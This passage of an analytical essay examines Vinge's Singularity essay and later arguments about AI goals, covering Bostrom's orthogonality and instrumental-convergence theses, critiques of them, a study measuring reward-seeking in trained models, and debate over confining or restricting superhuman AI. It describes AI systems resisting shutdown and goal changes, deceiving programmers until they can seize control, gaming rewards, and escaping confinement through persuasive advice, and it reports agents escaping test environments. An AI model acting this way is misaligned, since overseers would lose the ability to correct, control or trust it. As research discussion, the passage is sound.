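The rule's content is a separate problem, because different beings may want different things. A machine that treated people as it would like to be treated might give them more electricity and faster data links. Vinge's bibliography refers to "metalaw", a proposed body of law for intelligent beings of different natures. According to *Xenology*, the space lawyer Andrew Haley, who founded metalaw, argued as early as 1956 that it was a mistake to build it on the Golden Rule.

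In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes the same idea under the name "recurprocity". By this principle, a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well. He rates his confidence in the principle as high but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it. He gives the same rating to a principle under which a superintelligence puts its own needs above those of humans. In his list, he doesn't say which principle would prevail when the two conflict.

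Vinge claimed only that if people were able to follow the rule, it "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe." He was treating human conduct as evidence of how powerful minds behave, and people's treatment of animals makes that evidence discouraging.

### Yudkowsky's opposite verdict

Yudkowsky accepted more of Vinge's case than any other commentator in 1998. He held that every species that survives long enough goes through a Singularity, and that deliberately trying to avoid it would only make extinction more likely. He answered "Yes" to the question of whether the Singularity was a good thing, and "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, to what life would be like afterwards.

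He reasoned that he couldn't work out the ultimate good himself, so he should aim for minds that could. He thought superintelligent minds would be better at discovering what is good, more likely to be moved by it and better able to bring it about. He did not know whether they would upgrade people or take them apart for their atoms, but he said he would side with the superintelligent minds if he had to choose. He thought that if they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree after being raised to their level.

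This argument depends on a premise about values as much as Vinge's did. Yudkowsky said openly that he was assuming moral questions have true answers, and he admitted that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality instead depends on the observer and comes from evolution. His argument also depends on a mind acting on the moral truths it discovers. People often fail to do what they know they ought to do, and the definition of superhuman intelligence doesn't rule out the same failure in machines. Yudkowsky later reversed his position, but in 1998 he started from inevitability and incomprehensibility, as Vinge had, and reached the opposite conclusion by adding a different premise.

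Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with these comments and took this as a reason for care. He noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had drawn their power from pairing "good" with "inevitable", whether or not the claims were true. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and that people should watch how events unfold. The warning applies in part to his own essay, which pairs "inevitable" with "dangerous", because that combination can also win readers over before they have examined either claim.

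### Vinge's hopeful analogies

Two years before that exchange, Vinge addressed the fear behind his earlier analogies in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, written for the British science-fiction convention. People are frightened of the post-human era, he wrote, because they reason from how humans treat "the dumb animals", and on that basis they have much to fear. He then argued that two other models would fit the era much better.

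Vinge disputed the popular view that evolution means one creature succeeding at another's expense. He argued that bacteria and business corporations compete but also exchange so much that the losers' solutions often survive. He described the bacteria as a library of some four billion years' worth of solutions, which they search whenever doctors introduce a new antibiotic. When a company fails, very few of the people involved die. If the boundaries between post-human minds were as low, competition would be more like sharing, and the losers would continue to take part. The result "need not be a cruel world", he wrote, though it would still be frightening because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

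The new analogies are no stronger than the old ones, and one of Vinge's own examples counts against him. He noted that almost two billion years ago, free oxygen drove the bacteria that could not tolerate it from the Earth's open surface. Other microbes had released the oxygen as waste. The displaced bacteria survive today in airless places, and the library has lost nothing, but an unaltered human might reasonably fear the same fate. Sharing also requires a connection. Vinge expected minds separated from the rest by slow links to keep distinct identities, and people who declined to join the network would be among them. His optimism is mostly about knowledge and those who merge, whereas the fears of 1993 were about people who are left out.

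The two essays nevertheless rest on the same expectations about superhuman machines. Vinge compared the machines to farmers in one essay and to bacteria in the other, and his outlook changed from frightening to hopeful. His premises about speed and incomprehensibility do not determine which outlook is right.

### Too different for good and evil?

At the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge questioned whether "good" and "bad" are the right words. He argued that the usual frame of good and evil assumes isolated, unchanging minds joined by slow links, and that the new era would not contain such minds. Even the best case unsettled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating loop of tape, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. By 1998 he could imagine living for ten thousand years,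 but he said that to live for a billion he would have to become something much greater, and that he did not object to this.

This claim has some merit, since a promise made to one person is hard to interpret after that person has merged with three others. But it can't support "pretty bad", because if the frame of good and evil fails completely, the new era can't be good or bad in the ordinary sense.

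The frame also still fits anyone who lives through the transition as a separate human being. That person has the kind of mind it was made for, and killing or enslaving them would be as wrong as it is now. Vinge's goal of "benign treatment" for those who stay unaltered relies on this. He expected some ethics to survive, and saw hints of it in the Meta-Golden Rule and in possible rules for telling self from others by the speed of the connection between them.

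### Would amplified humans be safer?

Intelligence amplification might avoid strange minds, because the superhumans would start out as people. Vinge hoped that, in the best case, humans would become their own successors and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. His own worry about growth weakens this hope, because a mind that grows enough to lose its fellow-feeling for the person it once was may also lose it for other people. The benefit would therefore be greatest early on.

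He also doubted that people were a good starting point. Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, although in the modern economy losers often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be far kinder than one that grew out of "fang and talon". Spreading power evenly did not fully reassure him either. He wrote that even if the internet and all of humanity woke up together, readers could see the result as a nightmare, and he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

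The case for the newly built mind rests on its lack of inherited rivalry, but such a mind would also lack inherited sympathy unless somebody built it in. The writer Damien Broderick observed in 1998 that the long human past on the plains of Africa left people with impulses to love one another as well as to fear strangers and kill enemies. Vinge expected competition to favour more dangerous machines over safer but less able ones, which suggests that builders might put the rivalry back.

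Language models, which developers have built since, don't fit neatly on either side of his contrast. They have no evolutionary past, but they learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people are both cruel and kind. In *Ethical machines*, Good (1986) thought that a machine could derive ethical principles by analysing human behaviour and moral discussion. Its evidence would include factory farms and the arguments against them, and the machine could understand both without caring about either.

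Someone might still prefer amplification because people know roughly how good and how bad humans can be. Van Belle suggests that the moral views of superintelligent machines could vary far more widely than human ones, with the worst more malicious than people can imagine and the best kinder. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would then have a reason to favour amplification. But amplified humans would not clearly be safe, because they would have unfamiliar power, and people have often done harm when nobody could stop them.

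Vinge left the comparison open, and on his premises he was right to, because the answer depends on what each kind of mind would want. Good (1959) had made a similar point about machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and thought it might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

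## What did later arguments from an AI's goals add?

Good's advice to give machines the aim of serving people makes sense only if a machine's aim helps predict how it will behave. Vinge wrote little about aims in his essay. Several later writers tried to work out from a superhuman machine's goals what it would do and why it might be dangerous. In this literature, a machine's "goal" means the outcome it selects its actions to bring about, and having one need not involve any feeling.

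### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge first ran into the problem of predicting a superior mind as a young writer. In *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalls that he never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

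Later writers named a rule after Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. As in Yampolskiy's proof, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. The rule doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a child who has learned the best moves can predict a genius's play.

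Chess ratings summarise players' past results, and the gap between two players' ratings can be used to forecast the result of a game between them. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game.

| Rating gap (*d*) | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

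A player rated 800 Elo points below an opponent can't predict the opponent's next move, but knows to expect only about one point from a hundred games. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls this "Vingean uncertainty", in which an observer becomes more sure of the outcome and less sure of the moves as the other player gets stronger.

An onlooker can forecast who will win a chess game without relying on a forecast of the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the onlooker gives each a 5% chance. The onlooker would make the same forecast of the next move for a machine that picks among 20 legal moves at random. But any sensible onlooker would expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result.

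To use that fact, the onlooker must know whether Deep Blue is trying to win or lose. Suppose a player with an 800-point advantage is equally likely to try for either result and equally good at achieving both. The expected score is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.50, the same as for two equal players. Greater skill makes a one-sided game more likely, but it doesn't show which side will win. Vinge's readers were in much the same position, because he described minds of enormous ability without saying what they would try to do.

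Someone who knows a machine's goal may still be surprised by its method. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a program that had the task of evolving an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It did so in a way the experimenters would not have guessed, by turning the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. How the stronger player wins doesn't matter in chess, but a machine acting in the world could reach a harmless goal by steps that hurt people, so predicting that it will reach the goal is not enough to show that it is safe.

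In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue. The first is from the goal its designers chose, if they succeed in giving it that goal. The second is from human motives, which it may inherit if its makers copied it from a human brain. The third is from intermediate steps that many different goals may call for, which people can foresee without knowing the goal. Bostrom had started in 1998 with the designers' choice, and his argument was then hardly a warning.

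### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom's contribution to the 1998 exchange with Vinge contains an early argument from goals, which he called the "track hypothesis". It has three premises:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and can therefore influence their values.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will be good enough to make the world conform to those values.

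The world will probably settle into one of a fairly small number of end states. Each is the best possible state by the standard of some value that influential people held when the first superintelligence appeared. Bostrom compared the possible courses of history to tracks, because events that started along one would continue to its end.

For this reason, he thought that people who knew the builders' values could foresee much of the later world, although it might still be hard to work out which arrangement of matter contained the most of what the builders valued. He also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt some worthier purpose. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" one.

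The only mention of danger is a brief remark that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values if somebody made a serious mistake. The second premise makes that remark more important than it looks, because a superintelligence that never changes its fundamental values would never correct the mistake, and the world would stay on the wrong course permanently.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

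Yudkowsky gave almost the opposite advice in 1998. He thought it "a hideously bad idea to program an AI with arbitrary goals", because the words in a goal could change meaning. An order to serve humans would fail if "humans" came to include robots or "serve" came to mean exterminate. He wanted designers to let the AI reason its way to the right goals. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected its temporary goals to collapse and leave it inert.

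This plan relied on his assumption that moral questions have true answers which a superintelligence would find and act on. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says he had taken "a mysterious view of morality" and been wrong to argue that superintelligence would be moral. He changed his mind slowly. Around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality, but in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes his 2001 self as still fighting "a rearguard action against the truth". He kept assigning a higher probability to a different scenario and finding new justifications for the same plan, without saying he had been wrong.

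His later argument starts from the premise that human minds are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The second premise is that intelligence does not by itself lead a mind to human values. A machine will therefore have those values only if its makers put them there. The last premise is that a powerful machine will use whatever serves its goals. He concludes that a powerful machine without human values is likely to destroy people as a side effect.

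Yudkowsky illustrated the second premise with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which bug-eyed monsters carried off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, so that any mind would respond to it. In his later view, someone who expects every intelligent machine to be moved by kindness makes the same mistake.

In 1998 he thought superintelligences would exterminate people only for compelling reasons. He later thought a machine could do it without hating anyone, simply because it had another use for their atoms.

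### Omohundro's basic drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a more general reason to expect conflict. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues against the natural assumption that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, and he presented it in Memphis the next month, as he notes in his post *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

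1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that improves itself, protects itself and its goals, and obtains more resources.
2. A sufficiently advanced system that seeks goals will recognise this and act on it.
3. Some of those actions can harm people, who may need the same resources or want to switch the system off.

Therefore a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully unless its designers take care to prevent it.

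Omohundro called these tendencies drives, which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge that people struggle to resist. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though most people file one to avoid trouble.

Omohundro's argument also filled a gap in Vinge's case for runaway progress. Vinge had assumed that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones, but he gave no reason why they would want to. Omohundro's reason was that greater intelligence would help them achieve whatever else they wanted. But he also expected nearly all systems to protect their goals from change. That would give a machine a reason to delay building a successor if it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

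### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In 2012, Bostrom set out the argument as two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

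The orthogonality thesis counters the view Yudkowsky held in 1998 without denying that moral truths exist. Bostrom allowed that every fully rational agent might grasp such truths and be moved by them. But a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty that kind of rationality requires. The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have a goal people would dislike.

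The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Bostrom discussed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping their final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving their technology
- acquiring resources

He argued that even a modest goal might not limit the last of these. A machine that had to make just 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as checking did not set back its goals.

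In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined these theses with a claim about power. In outline:

1. The first superintelligence may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
2. Its final goals need not resemble human ones (orthogonality).
3. With most final goals, it would have reason to acquire resources without limit and remove threats (instrumental convergence).
4. People are made of useful matter, depend on resources that the machine could use, and might try to interfere with it.

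There is therefore reason to fear that creating a superintelligence would by default cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

In 1998 he had found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build the park-bench machine. By 2012 he thought it was probably easier to build a machine that cared only about the digits of pi than one with human values. The danger could now arise without anyone choosing a foolish goal, if people learned to make a machine intelligent before they learned to give it the goal they wanted.

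### The two cases side by side

| | Vinge's 1993 essay | The goal-based argument |
|---|---|---|
| What motives would superhuman minds have? | Mostly left open | Almost any final goal, but many of the same means |
| Why expect harm? | Loss of control, and analogies with animals | Conflict over resources and over control of the machine |
| Which routes does it cover? | Computers, networks, interfaces and biology | Mainly machines that pursue goals, above all one with no rivals |
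| What remedy does it suggest? | Better "initial conditions", perhaps through intelligence amplification | Give the machine suitable goals and keep it open to correction |
| What would count against it? | Very little before the event | Capable systems that give up resources, or accept new goals, when resisting would serve their old ones |

Later arguments from an AI's goals mainly improved the reason for expecting harm. Vinge's comparisons with animals leave open whether superhuman minds would treat people as pets, pests or livestock. The goal-based argument identifies what people and machines would be in conflict over, and it doesn't need the machine to resemble a farmer or a hunter. Soares and Fallenstein say there is no reason to expect an artificial agent to have a human lust for power, or to acquire a human sense of fairness automatically.

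The argument also turns the fear into research problems, of which Soares and Fallenstein name three: making a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are good for people, and ensuring that the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Their agenda includes "Vingean reflection", the study of how an agent can reason about a more intelligent one whose exact actions it can't foresee. This treats Vinge's obstacle to prediction as a technical problem. Engineers who approve the design of such a machine, or a machine that designs its own successor, must judge the design without knowing the individual decisions the new machine will make.

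The goal-based argument is easier to test than Vinge's, but still hard to test. Its defenders can say that a well-behaved system is still too weak to show the predicted behaviour, as Arbital did in 2016 about the machine learning of the time. They can also say that the system behaves well only because doing so currently serves its goal. Bostrom warned that a machine cooperating for that reason would change its behaviour at once if it came to expect that destroying humanity would serve its goal better. Good conduct in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about a system's goals, and researchers need tests in which different goals lead to different conduct.

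### What the essay had that the later arguments played down

Competition among many actors is central to Vinge's essay. He expected it to shape both who builds superhuman machines and which designs succeed. Bostrom's clearest results, by contrast, are about a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He acknowledged that if other powerful agents might exist, the reasons for acquiring resources would become complicated in ways that nobody fully understood.

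Competition could make some goals common even if no machine reasoned as Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Suppose there were 100 equally powerful systems with different goals, and one increased its resources by 10% a month while the other 99 stayed as they were. After 49 months, it would have more than all the others combined. Instrumental convergence would make the danger worse, but in this example a single expansionist system is enough to create it.

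Later versions of the argument restored part of Vinge's case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in six premises. One is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that act on their own. Another is that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive enough to use. The argument leaves room for the pressures Vinge emphasised, but it does not require that competition make the outcome inevitable.

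The goal-based argument applies poorly to routes that start with people. A person whose mind runs faster or has a direct link to a computer already has goals that other people roughly understand. Bostrom partly addressed this when he suggested that a copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. We can learn little about such minds from a claim about the whole range of possible goals. Vinge's questions about inherited rivalry and about what happens to sympathy as a mind grows are more useful in these cases.

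If minds can merge and divide, as Vinge expected, it may also be unclear which agent has the goal. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a population of advanced programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggested identifying agents by their final goals instead of by their bodies or memories. But a network of people and machines may have no single final goal, and without one it is hard to say what the network would treat as a means.

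### Do most goals really lead to the same means?

Philosophers have attacked the step from "this would be useful" to "a superintelligence would probably pursue it". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. A machine told only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be acting irrationally if it stopped to hoard resources first. In Bostrom's paperclip example, by contrast, the machine lost nothing by making extra effort. Much therefore depends on whether a goal includes a penalty for delay or effort.

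"Most goals" also needs a precise meaning. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a "random agent", which rationally pursues goals drawn at random. A means is convergent if such an agent is likely to choose it. Gallow similarly imagines a superintelligence called Sia. He randomly assigns how much each complete way the world could be is worth to Sia, with the same expected value for each, and asks what Sia would rationally choose.

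He proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds three biases, which appear only when Sia has at least three acts to choose from or faces a series of decisions.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to fall near the middle. Under Gallow's assumptions, the value of an act with four equally likely outcomes varies only half as much as the value of an act with one certain outcome, so the uncertain act is less often the best of several options and also less often the worst. This does not favour self-improvement. Gallow thinks that, if anything, it counts slightly against self-improvement, because greater intelligence would make Sia's future choices harder for her to foresee.

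Sia also leans toward keeping her desires. In his example, she can keep them and later choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. She therefore uses her present desires to compare the one outcome of changing them with the better of the two outcomes possible if she keeps them. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

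Finally, Sia leans toward choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose ten prizes come up one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she passes up the first prize nine times out of ten. Gallow shows that this tendency is different from a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Only one of her possible plans starts by stopping, while many start by pulling the trigger, so if she picks a complete plan and sticks to it, she will probably play.

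Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". His proofs do refute the idea that rationality alone pushes nearly every conceivable agent toward resources and power, but they are less damaging to Arbital's narrower version of the thesis. Most of Gallow's random desires have no pattern, so an agent can assign unrelated values to two worlds that differ by one paperclip. Arbital's version covers only goals that a short computer program could express and an agent could feasibly pursue. The test is whether at least 90% of those goals would favour a given means, although the answer rests on intuition instead of counting. This version is about goals such as making paperclips or diamonds, for which more matter and energy are plainly useful. Its defenders then have to show that real AI systems will have goals of this kind, which the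 orthogonality thesis can't establish.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the logic of Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. An example from Arbital shows why. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco helps a traveller get there, compared with doing nothing, but a $400 ticket does the same and leaves money for other things. To show that a means is convergent, one must compare it with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing.

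Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to serve any goal it still has. This seems right about what rationality requires at the moment of change. But an agent that foresees the change still has the old goal, and the change usually looks bad by that goal's standard. Gallow's example depends only on this earlier comparison, and he considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

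### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, but he distinguishes this from two stronger claims. The first is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The second, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

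A slight flaw in a machine's values would not support the strongest claim. As Thorstad says, a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those people want it to have, but that wouldn't make it dangerous. The flaw would have to make the machine care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the other goal outweighed this concern.

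Researchers have seen training produce wrong goals. One agent earned reward by minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He doubts that developers will have to give a superintelligence its goals as crude formulas, since language models already understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

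This reply makes it less plausible that a machine would destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally, but it shows much less about what a model would do. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine can understand morality perfectly and care about something else, and a model can describe good behaviour without being disposed to behave that way. But if developers no longer have to write the goal down, as Thorstad's example suggests, the question becomes which goal training leaves in the system.

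### What do trained systems pursue?

A trained system may have no stable goal. Thorstad notes that arguments for power-seeking usually assume an agent that optimises for some goal, and Gallow asks why a machine that plays chess or manages money should want anything. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a language model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Developers don't install a goal, so the model might learn to do what users want, to get high scores, or to follow a collection of habits with no single aim.

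*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to separate the first two possibilities. If a model is trying to please its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. But a model that starts writing code in a certain style after learning that the grader prefers it may want a high score, or may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained models further on synthetic documents stating as fact that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Because these claims don't appear in the test itself, the method is also less vulnerable to models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

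The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like a goal nobody chose. It also shows that what a model pursues can shift during training. A single run without safety training can't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

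More varied training might favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 chances to grow stronger if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 100. A habit that helps with every task, as reward-seeking might, gets 1,000 chances in both cases.

This possibility complicates one of Thorstad's replies. He expects wrong goals to become rarer as systems train in a broader range of environments. He is probably right about a goal like collecting keys, which would fail in most of them. But the same variety could strengthen a habit of pleasing the grader, because every environment has a grader. The result would resemble instrumental convergence, except that training would select for the habit and the model wouldn't have to reason that high scores are useful.

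A model that tries to please its grader would not necessarily try to seize power. Soares and Fallenstein thought that agents very good at maximising a reward signal would tend to seize control of the signal, and that punishing them for trying would only teach them to deceive their programmers until they could succeed. How far a reward-seeking model would go probably depends on how far ahead it looks. A model that cares only about its score on the present task has little use for resources that take years to acquire, but one that cares about all its future scores has a reason to stop people from changing the grader or switching it off. Højmark and colleagues' comparison shows whose wishes a model follows when those wishes conflict, but it can't distinguish between these two kinds of model, because either could side with the grader.

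## Why did the essay think confinement, rules and bans would all fail?

People would have less need to know what a superhuman machine wants if they could confine it, bind it with rules or agree never to build it. Vinge rejected all three options in about a page. His argument against confinement relies on the speed of a superhuman mind. His arguments against rules and bans rely on competition, so they are only as strong as his view of what rivals will do.

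### Walls that stop matter

Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but thought barriers or built-in rules could make them safe to use. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) discusses barriers mainly for nanotechnology, especially tiny machines that could copy themselves. He proposed that researchers work on these in "sealed assembler labs". The machines' small size makes this easier than it sounds. According to *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, a few cubic microns would be a large laboratory for many purposes. A wall one centimetre thick around a device that small is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity could burn the device up instantly.

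Drexler added layers of sensors to detect anything eating its way out. Wires had to pass through these layers to carry power and signals, and he worried that something might escape along a wire. He therefore made each wire very thin and from the best possible conductor. If an escaping machine replaced part of the wire with anything else, the electrical resistance would rise and reveal the escape.

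Physical containment is a sensible precaution against dangerous materials, but it does much less against a mind. A sealed lab is useful only if information comes out of it, and sending information out is all the confined mind in Vinge's essay needs to escape.

### Ninety-five seconds

Vinge asks readers to imagine living under house arrest, with little access to the outside world and masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over some years of their own time, readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

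At that ratio, a jailer who takes ten seconds to type a question keeps the prisoner waiting for what feels like almost four months. If the jailer then spends two minutes reading the reply, the prisoner has nearly four more years to plan the next one. The prisoner therefore has far more time to think than the jailers do. Vinge meant this to apply to a weakly superhuman mind, and a strongly superhuman one would presumably be harder to hold.

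But speed would free the prisoner only if the prisoner also wanted to leave, and readers supply that wish when they imagine being locked in a house. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argues for learning from the AI systems that now exist. The talk was introduced as a rethinking of earlier models, on the grounds that early writers had to extrapolate from human thinking because the AI of their time was rudimentary. Vinge's thought experiment clearly extrapolates in this way, since his prisoner is a person who thinks faster. The later argument from instrumental convergence partly supplies the missing motive, because it gives a machine with almost any goal a reason to prefer freedom. It doesn't apply to a machine that pursues no goal beyond answering the question in front of it.

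Vinge also assumes that the prisoner has years to plan an escape. Unlike a person under house arrest, who goes on thinking between visits, a program runs only when somebody runs it. Its keepers could slow it down, stop it after each answer or erase its memory, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one question to the next.

Finally, the argument against confinement depends on the jailers being unable to tell good advice from bad. Whether they can tell varies with the question. They can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, however clever and untrustworthy the source, but they may not find out for years whether advice on running an economy was good. Drexler wanted people to examine a machine's results before using them, and his plan works best where an answer is much easier to check than to find.

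Drexler also had an answer to speed. He thought AI systems could control other AI systems, much as societies already use institutions to keep other institutions in check. In a note to the book, he adds that not every AI system has to be trustworthy, as long as some are and can help people plan precautions for the rest. A guard that thinks as fast as the system it guards would cancel the million-to-one advantage. Drexler also counted on that ratio for defence. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could put a million years of engineering into protective systems in one year. But people would have to make the first trustworthy guard without another one to check it.

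Vinge concluded that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", which is more than his thought experiment shows. He makes a good case that a fast mind would escape if it wanted to, had plenty of time and could freely advise people who acted on what it told them. People could deny it some of those conditions, but a machine that runs slowly, forgets everything between questions and answers only what its keepers can verify is much less useful. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments, so confinement can fail long before machines are a million times faster than their overseers.

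### Rules that make a weaker machine

Vinge argued that built-in rules such as Asimov's fictional laws would fail because they would make machines safer but less capable, and those machines would lose out to unrestricted ones.

Vinge still found Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. These figures count slightly against his argument. If rules halved the servant's ability, it would need 0.2% of its time instead of 0.1%, and its owner would hardly notice. But the loss matters when two owners are trying to beat each other, because a machine slightly worse than the rival's may then be useless.

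So Vinge was describing a trade-off between safety and performance, which favours the dangerous machine only under certain conditions:

- The rules reduce a kind of performance that users care about.
- People who choose the unrestricted machine escape much of the harm it may cause.
- No authority imposes the same rules on all the rivals.
- The rivals are so close that the lost performance affects who wins.

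Rules don't always make a machine worse at its job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's later work describes a translation program that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns, but doesn't have the goal of taking over the world or even of getting better at translating. Users lose nothing when such goals are left out. The review also describes hypothetical services that invent cars, run presidential campaigns and steer large companies. Vinge's trade-off is more plausible for these services, because a company that stops to approve every step may lose to a rival whose machine acts by itself.

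Some safety also improves performance. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that developers will have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to work in the real world. A machine that often ruins its owner's files will not sell. This gives developers a reason to prevent failures that show up early and hurt the customer, but not failures that happen once or hurt strangers.

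Whether a company restricts its machine can depend on how much of the harm it has to pay for. Suppose an unrestricted machine earns a company $100 million a year and a restricted one earns $90 million, but the unrestricted machine has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. Its expected damage is then $20 million a year. Counting everyone's losses, the restricted machine is better, by $90 million to $80 million, and a company that had to pay for all the damage would choose it. If the company pays only a tenth of the damage, its expected bill is $2 million, and it prefers the unrestricted machine, by $98 million to $90 million. It would choose the restricted machine only if it had to pay more than half of the damage.

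Liability law can raise that share only up to a point, because a company can't pay for an accident that costs more than the company is worth. The law therefore deters the largest accidents least, and for those society depends more on rules that bind everyone in advance. If all rivals must accept the same loss of performance, none falls behind by obeying.

The leader in a race may also be far enough ahead to be cautious. Drexler recommended that the cooperating democracies keep a lead large enough to proceed carefully, and he warned that they might well panic if they thought they could lose. Vinge's argument about rules is therefore strongest when the race is close and no authority governs the racers.

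### Two claims about bans

Vinge argues that competition would defeat any ban. He claims that if some people forbid an advance in automation, others will get it first. He also claims that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He joins the two claims with "In fact", as though they supported each other.

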